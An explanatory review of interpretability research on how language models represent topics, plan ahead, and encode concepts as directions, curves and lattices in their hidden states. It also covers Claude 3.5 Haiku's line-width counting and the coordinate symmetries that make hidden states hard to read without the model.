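Models seem to look ahead about as far as is useful for the task. In the grammar, information about the tenth token would hardly help the model choose the next one, and the shared information fades quickly. In path-finding, the model can't choose a good first step without some information about the later ones, and the shared information persists. Rhyme is in between, because a model can write most of a line without having chosen its last word.

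The training objective has made less difference. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once, which should encourage looking ahead, but found no consistent difference overall. On the grammar, mutual information declined only slightly more slowly. On long paths, mutual information was a little more even along the path and accuracy rose from 60% to 85%, but on short paths the extra objective didn't help.

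Training on a particular task can make a model's next few tokens much easier to read. In Xu and colleagues' study, they were easier to read from the specially trained 7B model than from Qwen3-32B on every task, especially the structured ones. But the 7B model's reasoning was also about a tenth as long and more regular, so its words would have been easier to predict anyway. Special training didn't make the answer to the Parity task appear any earlier.

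In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the probe's correlation for answer length was 0.41–0.64 in base models and 0.80–0.85 in instruction-tuned ones. For reasoning steps, base models reached 0.63–0.84, about the same as tuned models. The researchers conclude that models need fine-tuning to plan the structure of an answer, but their figures support this only for length. The length of a tuned model's answer may also be easier to predict from the question, which would raise the correlation even if the model planned no further ahead.

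## Topic structure: how a model tracks what a text is about

The question "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" makes "plankton" more likely than "mortgage" to appear in the answer, whether or not the model has planned anything. Statisticians describe this with a hidden variable called a topic. In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a widely used topic model, each topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, and each document has its own mixture of topics. To produce a word, LDA picks a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic. Only the words are visible, so software infers the topics by finding words that tend to occur together.

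Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, fitted 20 topics to Wikipedia articles. One topic's top words included "storm", "hurricane", "winds" and "damage", and another's included "war", "forces" and "battle". The researchers named the topics themselves, and the names are only rough. For example, the topic they called "Politics" also has "school" and "university" among its top words.

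A topic describes the text so far and a plan concerns text to come, but the topic also helps predict later words, so a probe can find signs of upcoming text in a model that tracks its topic without planning. Classical methods for finding segment boundaries, the places where the subject changes, look at how consistent the vocabulary is, as *Membox* (2026) describes them. This doesn't require knowing what the text on either side is about. Style is harder to separate from topic. A forecast and a poem about the same storm differ in style, and style also makes some words more likely, so LDA may well produce a "topic" that is really a style.

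### How a few words shift the odds

Suppose every document is about either weather or war, equally often, and five of the words have these (invented) probabilities:

| Word | In weather texts | In war texts |
|---|---|---|
| storm | 4% | 1% |
| damage | 3% | 2% |
| forces | 1% | 4% |
| winds | 5% | 1% |
| battle | 1% | 5% |

For documents with one topic each, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, give the best possible prediction in two steps. The first works out how probable each topic is, and the second averages the topics' predictions:

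p(topic | text) ∝ p(topic) × product of p(word | topic) over the words so far

p(next word | text) = Σ p(next word | topic) × p(topic | text)

| Text so far | Probability of weather | "winds" next | "battle" next |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 50% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| storm | 80% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| storm, damage | 86% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| storm, damage, forces | 60% | 3.4% | 2.6% |

"Storm" is four times as likely in weather texts as in other texts, so it multiplies the odds that the text is about weather by four. "Damage" multiplies them by only 1.5, and "forces" divides them by four. The order of the words doesn't affect the result.

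### Why next-word prediction rewards inferring a topic

A model that gave "winds" a probability of 3% throughout would have a higher training loss than one that followed the table. Zhang and colleagues generalize the argument with de Finetti's theorem. If reordering the words of a text never changes its probability, then a perfect next-word predictor must make the same predictions as someone who infers a hidden variable and averages over its possible values. Word order does matter in real text, but a text's subject depends on it much less than its grammar does.

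Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had used a similar idea to explain how models pick up a task from examples. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 favours "Polish". On their account, each training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography, which a model has to infer to continue the document coherently. The model infers a concept from the examples in a prompt in the same way. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions become optimal as examples accumulate, if the concepts are distinct enough. The proof is about the predictions of a model that fits its training distribution exactly, so it doesn't establish what the hidden states contain.

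A model can also predict fairly well without any stored topics. Cagnetta and Christensen describe a rule that only counts words:

p(next word is w) = (times w has appeared + 1) / (words so far + vocabulary size)

After "storm, damage", this rule makes another "storm" more likely, but it gives "winds" and "battle" the same probability because neither has appeared. It is the best rule for a topic that is new to the model.

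They trained one-layer transformers on artificial documents with a vocabulary of 64 tokens. With 32 topics, the predictions matched those of an ideal predictor that knows the topics, and with 8,192 topics, they matched the counting rule. This fits their theory that a model learns the topics only once it has trained on more tokens than the number of topics times the vocabulary size. After that, the context it needs to recognise the right topic grows with the logarithm of the number of topics, so picking one of 1,024 takes only about twice as much context as picking one of 32. These tests measured only predictions, so they don't show where in the network the topics are represented.

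*How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) examines where a transformer could encode topics. It analyses a one-layer transformer that fills in missing words, assuming that documents are infinitely long and that topics share no words. In this setting, either the words' starting vectors or the attention layer could encode topics alone. The starting vectors of words from the same topic could become more similar, or attention between those words could become stronger. BERT, a real model trained to fill in missing words, shows the first pattern. Its vector for "frog" is closer to those for "toad" and "lizard" than to those for "Mozart" or "calculus". These similarities are knowledge about words, like the scales from soft to hard that Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) found inside Llama models in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. This knowledge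 is stored in the weights, which are the same for every text, so the topic of a particular text has to be represented in the hidden states.

### Reading the topic from hidden states

Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on a language model's final layer to predict the topic mixture LDA assigns to a document. On Wikipedia articles, the probe's top topic matched LDA's 88.5% of the time for the largest GPT-2 they tested and 58.1% of the time for a GPT-2 with random weights. Guessing would give 5%. The random network does this well because its hidden states still preserve a lot of information about the input words.

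The score needs careful interpretation because LDA works out its mixtures from word counts alone, and the probe might be counting words itself. In a test on artificial documents, a simple table of word vectors, trained together with the probe, found the main topic 85.8% of the time, compared with 82.8% for the transformer's hidden states. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the probe was just counting words by training five transformers on documents from five different topic models and probing each transformer on all five sets. The probes did well only on the set their transformer had trained on. If the hidden states had contained only a list of the words, the probes should have done well on every set, so training had made the relevant topics easier to read. The study didn't change the hidden states, so it can't show that the models used the topic information in them.

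Experiments with abstract symbols provide better causal evidence. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, argue that if the hidden variable can change during a sequence, the model's vector should hold the probability of each value the variable could currently have. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave ordinary pretrained models sequences in which each symbol depends on an unseen mode that sometimes switches, much as a text can switch topic. In Qwen3-1.7B, a linear probe could read off the correct probabilities of the modes. The researchers then replaced the hidden state at one position with the state from another sequence. In later layers, this moved the model's prediction to the symbol that fit the other sequence.

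In the first three layers, when modes lasted a long time and the symbols were noisy, the probe already did well, but replacing the whole state had no effect. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the probe worked but replacement failed entirely. That failure is ambiguous because OLMo is poor at the task and the score counts only outputs that match the ideal prediction, so a successful swap that led to a bad prediction would look like a failure. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the answer from a window of recent symbols and don't carry out the full inference. A model may therefore use something topic-like that is cruder than the ideal calculation.

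### Features that last

A model's representation of a topic should persist after the word that revealed the topic. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured how long a hidden state keeps pointing along a feature's direction after the feature has been active. In both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the signal faded more slowly in real documents than in text made by splicing together sentences from different documents. Both kinds of text had grammatical sentences, so sentence grammar alone doesn't explain the difference.

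Ordinary sparse autoencoders treat each token separately, so Luo and colleagues built one whose features carry some of their past activity forward:

s(t) = λ × s(t − 1) + (1 − λ) × a(t)

Here a(t) is the feature's activity on the current token, s(t) is the running value used to rebuild the hidden state, and training sets λ for each feature. A token's contribution halves after about seven tokens at λ = 0.9 and after about 69 at λ = 0.99. Most features decayed quickly. A probe using only the slowest features predicted the current subject nearly as well as one using features chosen with subject labels.

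Slow features can also carry style or the task at hand, since those last as well. The researchers intervened on slow features and changed a model's judgement when it was monitoring long texts for malicious instructions. This shows that slow features are useful for one safety task, but not whether the model uses them to stay on its subject when it writes.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar division. Its high-level features, which are trained to stay similar across nearby tokens, group questions by subject, while its low-level features group tokens by grammar. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, go further and derive the standard sparse autoencoder's training objective from a topic model related to LDA. They infer that features are themes rather than directions for steering. If they are right, a feature can describe a text's topic very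 well and still be a poor means of changing what the model writes.

Another way to remove word-by-word detail is to average it out. In preliminary results published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the residual stream over all tokens in one turn of a conversation and trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the average. They compared it with an ordinary sparse autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B. In one example, the assistant wrongly says that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while those of the autoencoder trained on averages were about wrong answers to number puzzles.

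A Claude model acting as judge preferred the averaged features 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. They were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, at 74% compared with 95% for the ordinary features, because the ordinary features often name particular words. Both tests measure only how well the features describe a turn. The researchers compute the average after the turn ends, and the model never holds it at any one position. Good features for the average fit equally well with a model that keeps a running summary of the conversation and one that spreads the information over hundreds of tokens and looks it up when needed.

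### A text that changes subject halfway

In the two-topic example, suppose a text uses "storm" ten times and then turns to war. If each document has only one topic, the odds of weather have reached about a million to one, and it takes ten occurrences of "forces" to bring them back to even. If the topic has a 1% chance of switching at each word, three are enough. Tracking a topic well therefore depends on allowing for topic changes, and a boundary in the text is a useful hint that the topic might change.

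Hidden states respond to sentence boundaries. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) tracked Qwen3-4B as it processed stories and found that the next token became harder to predict after the end of a sentence. The path of the hidden states from word to word turned more sharply just before the boundary, then briefly straightened at the boundary. Most sentences in a story continue the same subject, so this is a response to boundaries in general rather than to topic changes in particular. The measurements don't show whether the response affects what the model predicts.

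A model reading someone else's text can't predict the next subject without some hint, but when it is writing, its hidden states might already encode what comes next. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this at paragraph breaks. They had Llama 3.2 3B write articles and saved its hidden states at each break. A linear map converted those states into a vector that a separate program could decode into text. An AI judge then compared that text with the paragraph the model wrote next.

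The two were at least in related fields 76% of the time. Text generated from a blank prompt managed 4%, and text generated from the real paragraph's first ten tokens managed 51%. (The decoded text was much better on theme than on detail.)

These baselines do not use the paragraphs already written. In an article about migraines, the next paragraph will nearly always be about migraines, so a map that captured only the current topic could score well. The 76% is therefore good evidence that the state at a break contains the article's subject, but weak evidence that it contains anything specific to the next paragraph.

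Pochinkov and colleagues also used a more direct method to test consecutive paragraphs on different subjects, such as blockchain and then Mayan architecture. They gave Gemma 2 9B a blank prompt, replaced the hidden states at its last token with states saved from the original text, and let the model continue writing. They then measured how similar the output was in meaning to the real second paragraph. Over 20 pairs of subjects, the average similarity was 0.12 for states saved before the break between paragraphs, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The new subject therefore appears in the hidden states at the break, before the first word about it, and hardly at all earlier.

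A state saved before the break may score low even if it contains something about the next subject, because it makes the model finish the current sentence on the old one. To check for this, the researchers replaced an ordinary token near the real break with a paragraph break and repeated the procedure. With the break five tokens too early, the score was 0.45, not far below the 0.62 at the proper place. So the model could often find the next subject when given a break in the middle of the old paragraph. Results varied a lot from token to token, and the researchers conclude that a break has this effect only in some cases.

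The model may simply have been looking up the second subject in the prompt. One of the prompts asks for 50 words about cleaning a house and then 50 about either kidney disease or monster trucks. The instruction names the second subject, so an attention head can retrieve it from there at the break between the two passages. The model would then be retrieving the subject when it is needed, as Qwen3 models do when they retrieve a rhyme near the end of a line.

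*Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (2025) analyses topic changes that happen without an instruction, using a simplified attention model in which each topic ranks tokens by priority. The topic can change only if some lower-priority token has appeared more often than any of the higher-priority ones. In that model, the text already written causes the change, and no advance representation of the new topic is needed. None of these experiments examined the internals of a large model during a spontaneous topic change.

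Pochinkov and colleagues did make one intervention for announced changes. To see which layers determined the subject, they combined the break's lower-layer states from the kidney version with its upper-layer states from the truck version, and vice versa. Layers 25 to 35 of 42 mattered most. However, the model was again writing from a blank prompt, where the break was its only source of information. A test of whether a model relies on the break in normal use would have to swap the state there while leaving the instruction and the first paragraph in place, then check whether a paragraph due to be about kidneys was about trucks instead. The rhyming experiments give reason to doubt that it would be, because Llama-3.1-70B hardly used the rhyme information at its line break.

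## Semantic coordinates: directions, curves and hierarchies

To choose between "uneasy" and "terrified" in a poem about fear, a model needs a semantic coordinate as well as the topic. This coordinate can be a straight direction or a curve in the space of hidden states. Most research on semantic coordinates starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, but those papers don't all mean the same thing by it.

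### Three meanings of "direction"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions:

1. A concept is a difference between vectors. "Queen" minus "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man", and that shared direction represents gender.
2. A concept is what a linear probe reads from a hidden state.
3. A concept is what steering changes. Adding the right vector turns a text about a man into one about a woman and leaves everything else alone.

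These can be different directions even in a very simple case. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, and four words have these (invented) states:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (0, 0) | queen (2, 1) |
| French | roi (0, 2) | reine (2, 3) |

The difference from male to female is (2, 1) in both languages, so (2, 1) is the right steering vector. A gender probe should ignore language, so it has to give "king" and "roi" the same score. The direction (1, 0) does this, giving 0 for both men and 2 for both women. Steering "king" along the probe's direction, by adding (2, 0), produces the correct gender score of 2 but also disturbs the language. A language probe that ignores gender has the direction (−1, 2), which gives 0 for English words and 4 for French ones, but it gives −2 for the new state.

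Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give the general reason in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Probes and steering vectors change according to different rules when the coordinates used to describe the space change. Software stores both as lists of numbers of the same length, but the space alone doesn't determine how to convert one into the other.

At the last layer, Park and colleagues can connect the three versions exactly. There, the log of the odds of "queen" against "king" is h multiplied by the difference between the two words' rows in the output matrix W. If the differences for all such pairs point the same way, that one direction reads gender for every pair. They also define a new product of two vectors u and v:

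⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

Here C describes how the rows of W spread out in different directions. If angles are measured with this product, concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular, and the probe's direction and the steering vector coincide. In the example, this would mean stretching and slanting the plane until gender and language are at right angles.

Lee and colleagues note that this theory covers only the last layer, while probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why. They also distinguish the strong hypothesis that models represent all features as directions from the weak hypothesis that models represent some features this way. Several counterexamples contradict the strong hypothesis. The weak one is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any counterexample is a feature it doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues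 recommend that researchers always specify the model, layer, feature and test data, and say whether they are claiming that the feature can be decoded or that the model uses it.

### More concepts than dimensions

A single hidden state has to carry many concepts at once. The usual assumption is that it's a sum of a few of them:

h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + a₃c₃ + …

Each c is a concept's direction, each a is how strongly that concept is present, and nearly all the a's are zero. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", whose state might combine France, capital cities and art, but probably not baseball.

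Models presumably need to represent far more concepts than there are numbers in a hidden state, which has a few thousand, so the concepts' directions can't all be perpendicular. Researchers call this packing superposition. For example, three concepts can fit in two dimensions with directions 120° apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of the state with a concept's direction gives a reading for that concept.

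| Concepts present | Hidden state | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The errors in these readings are called interference. They do no harm when only A is present, since a later layer can treat negative readings as zero. When A and B are both present, each reads at half its true strength, and when all three concepts are present, every reading is zero. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together. It is also easier in spaces with many dimensions, where random directions are usually close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. It is −0.5 for any two of the three directions here, but typically about 0.014 in size for two random directions in 5,120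 dimensions.

Kozlowski and Boutyline found that the overlaps between concepts are meaningful, not just interference from packing concepts together. They compared Llama models with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as beautiful–ugly. For each scale, they built an axis in the model by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites. The words' positions along these axes correlated with the human ratings on all 32 scales, with coefficients from just over 0.3 to over 0.8.

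The axes also overlapped in the same pattern as the scales in the survey. Three dimensions accounted for over 45% of the variation among the 32 axes in Llama 3.2 3B and over 33% in Llama 3.1 70B. If the axes had been perpendicular, three dimensions would have accounted for about 9%.

They then tested whether the overlaps affect what the model does. They added one axis to the hidden states at a word, for example to push "piano" towards "beautiful", and asked the model to place the word on another scale, such as soft–hard. The answers shifted roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two axes. The shifts were much smaller in the 70B model, but so were the effects of steering on the intended scale. Some spillover is just arithmetic, because adding one axis also adds a little of every axis that overlaps with it. Still, the answers moved, so later layers do respond to these directions. The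 experiment didn't test whether the model uses them when it chooses between "uneasy" and "terrified" in the middle of a poem.

### Maps, timelines and circles

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 and Pythia models to predict the latitude and longitude of places, and dates such as when a book came out. According to Lee and colleagues, accuracy levelled off about halfway through the layers. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. A single direction couldn't represent the months this way, because it would put December and January at opposite ends of a line. These circles are among the counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis.

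*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports the same circles, timelines and maps in simple word-embedding models. These models give each word one fixed vector, learned only from which words occur near each other, and they do no reasoning. This is a good reason to be cautious about concluding that a language model has a map and a calendar and consults them.

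Their explanation starts from a score for each pair of words i and j:

M(i, j) ≈ log [ p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j)) ]

The score is high if the two words occur together more often than they would by chance. A word-embedding model assigns each word a vector so that the product of two vectors approximates the score of their words. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that each season scores 1 with itself, 0.2 with the seasons next to it and −0.4 with the opposite season. The average score is 0.25, and subtracting it leaves 0.75, −0.05 and −0.65. In two dimensions, the best choice is to put winter at (0.84, 0), spring at (0, 0.84), summer at (−0.84, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.84). Their products are 0.7, 0 and −0.7, which are close to the target values, and the seasons lie on a circle in the right order.

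Karkada and colleagues prove that if a pair's score depends on how far apart the two words are in the year, the coordinates are sines and cosines, with the slowest waves largest. A plot of the two main dimensions shows a circle, and further dimensions add ripples. Years in history don't repeat, so they form an open curve. A linear probe can read the date from such a curve by adding up several waves, and each additional wave makes it more accurate.

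The months still formed a circle in the right order when the researchers removed all co-occurrences between months from statistics on Wikipedia (they left out "May", which is also a verb). Other words also indicate the season. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August".

So finding a map or a circle inside a model, or decoding positions from it, is weak evidence that the model computes with that shape. It isn't evidence against this either, since a model may well use a shape it learned from the statistics of text. Yao and colleagues cite the circles for days and months as a case where a two-dimensional structure does mediate a model's computation and no single direction is enough.

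But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't add months by moving around the circle they form. When asked "what month is six months after August?", the model adds six to August's eight to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than going halfway round the circle. The features it uses for the addition repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers, rather than every 12. It uses the same features to add with other cyclic concepts. The circle may still help it convert between months and numbers.

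### Hierarchies and lattices

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite in the way that "male" has "female". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives such concepts a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. The paper derives the rule that the step from a general concept to a more specific one is perpendicular to the general concept's vector. If "animal" is (2, 0), "mammal" could be (2, 1) and "bird" (2, −1). Moving from mammal to bird then changes only the second number, so the text stays just as much about animals. Three alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, form the corners of a triangle, and larger sets form similar shapes with more corners. The researchers checked this on Gemma and Llama 3 with over 900 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in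 a hierarchy.

However, right angles are very common in high-dimensional spaces. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same right angles and shapes appear practically everywhere, including in places where they shouldn't. Lee and colleagues explain a problem with one way of showing that the right angle between "animal" and the step to "mammal" is special. The test replaces "animal" with a random vector r, so the step becomes mammal − r. Because this step contains −r, it is far from perpendicular to r whichever r is chosen. If mammal and r are equally long, the cosine is about −0.7. The contrast with the real hierarchy therefore comes from the subtraction. Rescaling the space so that word vectors spread equally in all directions, as the product with C⁻¹ does, can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular. Some of the geometry may thus come from the method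 used to display it.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, builds hierarchies from attributes. Each attribute, such as "has feathers", has a direction d and a threshold τ, and a word has the attribute if its vector v satisfies

v · d ≥ τ

Each attribute divides the space in two, and a concept is the region where all its attributes hold. "Bird" might require flying, feathers and eggs. "Eagle" adds hunting, so its region lies inside that of "bird". The meet of two concepts is the region where the attributes of both hold, and their join is the smallest concept that covers both. A collection of concepts in which every pair has a meet and a join is called a lattice.

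In three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, attribute directions fitted on some words predicted the attributes of other words. F1 scores reached 83% for animals, compared with about 45% for random directions. Comparing words' attributes also recovered WordNet's hierarchy, with F1 scores of up to 77%. GPT-4o supplied the attribute labels treated as correct, so the first result partly measures agreement between language models.

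The combinations are less convincing. The join of "dog" and "wolf" gave sensible results such as "predator" and "canine", but the top results for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" included "pony", "stallion" and "mare", which are not zebras.

Xiong also proves that thresholded directions always produce a lattice. This result isn't specific to language models, because any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes, even one filled in at random, produces a lattice. The evidence for the account is therefore the match with WordNet. The experiments read vectors without changing them, so they don't show whether a model uses the lattice when it generates text.

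### How Claude 3.5 Haiku knows when to end a line

The clearest case of a model computing with coordinates is the prediction of line breaks in fixed-width text. Old emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict the next line break, a model has to compute how many characters are left in the line and whether the next word fits, but its input is tokens, which aren't labelled with their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42, which leaves eight. The likely next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break instead.

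The computation goes roughly like this:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break. They combine a rough count of tokens, at about four characters each, with a correction for unusually long or short ones.
2. The model stores the result as a point on a curve, with 1 character at one end and 150 at the other.
3. At each line break, it stores the width of the line just finished on a second, similar curve.
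4. Other attention heads compare the two curves to find how many characters are left.
5. Late in the network, the model compares this number with the length of the word it expects next.

The curve in step 2 twists through six dimensions, which capture 95% of the variation between the average states for different counts. A linear probe would not have revealed this, because it explains 98.5% of the variance in the count, which might suggest that the model stores the count along a single direction.

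A straight line would work poorly, though, because neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to tell 41 from 42. Spacing 150 counts that far apart along a line would require some very long vectors, and the rescaling inside each layer would then squeeze the counts together. On a winding curve, all the vectors can have similar lengths and still be well separated.

The curve also makes step 4 possible. If the count and the width were single numbers, the product of query and key would grow as either got larger, without peaking near the end of the line. On a unit circle, the product of two points is the cosine of the angle between them. If each character takes up 2°, a count of 42 is at 84° and a width of 50 is at 100°. A head that turns the count forward by 16° moves it to 100°, where the product reaches its maximum of 1. The same turn works for a count of 72 and a width of 80, or for any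 line with eight characters left.

The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the heads do essentially this. Each head rotates one curve relative to the other by a fixed offset, so that it attends strongly to the line break when the end of the line is near. The model needs all of these heads, with their different offsets, to distinguish every distance. One of them alone gives much the same output with 5 characters left as with 17.

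The final decision is to break the line if the next word is longer than the number of characters left. The model represents these two lengths in nearly perpendicular parts of the space, so a flat boundary can separate "break" from "don't break". On real text, such a boundary ranked a true line break above a non-break 91% of the time. Like the choice of "an" before "accountant", the decision depends on a word the model hasn't written yet.

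This account survives several interventions:

- Deleting the six dimensions in an early layer made predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, and hardly affected other tokens.
- Replacing the average state for 42 characters with that for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Changing only the six dimensions was enough.
- Editing the number of characters left had the same kind of effect.

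The researchers also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which previously had a probability of 79%. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that severely disrupted the prediction mostly came from code, and the disruption was correlated with how much the string diverted the heads' attention.

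Some parts remain unexplained, such as how the model determines the width when earlier lines differ in length. Evidence from outside Anthropic is more mixed. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports features in open models that are most active at particular positions in a line, as in Claude. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), deleting a spiral-shaped representation of the count at layer 5 had little effect at the line widths the model normally handled, but errors grew as lines got wider. Training a model to arrange its counts in an ideal spiral also produced a larger average error than ordinary training on the task (7.3 characters against 4.6). It seems that either the model had other ways of keeping count on ordinary lines or its real curve differs from the ideal one.

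### Directions and curves together

If the line count is a curve, a simple sum of concept vectors can't fully describe it. However, Gurnee and colleagues also found ten sparse features spaced along the curve, each active over its own range of counts. Two or three of them at a time are enough to reconstruct the curve almost exactly. Someone looking only at the features would see ten separate directions and could miss that they describe one curve.

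Mackey and colleagues combine the two descriptions in one formula:

h = (a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …) + (p₁ + p₂ + …)

The c's are directions, as before. Each p is a point on a curved shape, such as a position on the circle of months. The method separates the two parts using the tangent space, the set of directions in which a state can move and still resemble one the model would produce.

A concept with its own direction can become stronger or weaker, which makes its vector longer or shorter. If the vector is (1, 0), nearby states include (0.9, 0) and (1.1, 0), so the tangent runs along the vector. On a circle around the origin, the tangent at (1, 0) is vertical, at right angles to the vector. Projecting a hidden state onto its tangent space therefore keeps the parts that lie along concept directions and removes the parts that lie on circles. For other curves, the separation is only approximate.

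They tested this on a small network with 16 numbers in its hidden state. They trained it both to add numbers on a dial with 53 positions, for which it used two circles, and to reproduce a short list of numbers, for which it used directions. When they kept only the tangent part of the state, the network still reproduced the list almost perfectly but did no better than chance at addition. Keeping only the rest had the opposite effect. This is strong causal evidence, though the network had enough dimensions to keep everything perpendicular, and a language model doesn't.

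In three language models with 3 to 7 billion weights, the researchers measured how well each part of the state revealed the concepts the model was using. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the tangent part alone did better than the full state on five of six sets of tests, and about as well on the sixth. In the other two models, it did worse on intermediate results in arithmetic, and in OLMo-2 7B the non-tangent part did better on these than the full state. These results fit the idea that models use directions for most concepts and curves for quantities. But the tool used to read the states was a linear map, which may favour directions, and the researchers didn't test what these models would write with either part removed.

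## Whether the coordinates can be read without the model that made them

A hidden state from the middle of a poem about fear might be 5,120 numbers long, and some combination of them may place the text on a scale from unease to terror. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that countless rotated versions of the same model behave identically. A single hidden state doesn't show which version it came from, so someone who had only those numbers couldn't find the combination.

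### One model, many sets of numbers

Take a model whose final hidden state has just two numbers, h = (2, 1). The output matrix W has the row (1, 0) for "night" and (0, 1) for "day", so the scores are 2 and 1, and softmax gives 73% and 27%. Now rotate the space by about 53°, using a matrix A with the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The state becomes Ah = (0.4, 2.2). With the old W, "day" would now have the higher score. But if W A⁻¹ replaces W, the rows are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the scores are the same as before:

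"night": 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 2

"day": −0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.2 = 1

The first number was the score for "night" before the rotation, but now neither number is the score for anything. The same cancellation, (W A⁻¹)(A h) = W h, works for any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo.

It also works inside the network. A feed-forward block reads the stream through a matrix W_in, applies a function f to each of its internal units, and writes back through W_out. Replacing these matrices with W_in A⁻¹ and A W_out gives

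A h + A W_out f(W_in A⁻¹ A h) = A (h + W_out f(W_in h))

The function f receives the same inputs as before, so it places no limit on A. But f does limit changes of coordinates among the block's own units, because mixing them before applying f gives a different result from mixing them afterwards. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) therefore only reorders those units. *ARO* (2026) points out that the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix must share one A in the stream.

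Normalisation restricts A. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a state by its overall size and then multiplies each number by its own learned gain. Stretching the space in one direction changes the sizes of different states by different factors, so A may only rotate or reflect the space, or rescale it evenly. The gains also rule out a 53° rotation, because each gain acts on one number and the rotation mixes the numbers. A quarter-turn is allowed because it only swaps the two numbers and flips a sign.

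In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) proves that with distinct gains left in place, reorderings and sign flips are the only rotations or reflections that leave a network's outputs unchanged. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the numbers, which rules out flipping signs individually. Sweeney applied random permitted changes to seven networks, and their outputs changed by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping individual signs in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed its outputs by 105.8.

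These restrictions don't make the numbers readable. Sign flips alone give 2^5,120 equivalent versions of a model with 5,120 numbers in its stream. Software can also merge the gains into neighbouring matrices, after which any rotation can be applied without changing the model's output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to convert LayerNorm models so that they can be rotated in the same way.

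### Fitting a reader

Interpreting a number in a model's hidden state requires a tool suited to that model. The tool can be a probe or, as in the logit lens, the model's own output matrix.

Sweeney's tests show that a tool can fail badly if it doesn't match a model's coordinates. With a small add-on, Qwen2.5-1.5B classified sentiment with 94.5% accuracy. Sweeney then scrambled the model's coordinates by reordering them and flipping signs. When he adjusted the add-on for both changes, accuracy was 94.4%. When he adjusted it only for the reordering, accuracy was 52.3%, about the same as with no add-on.

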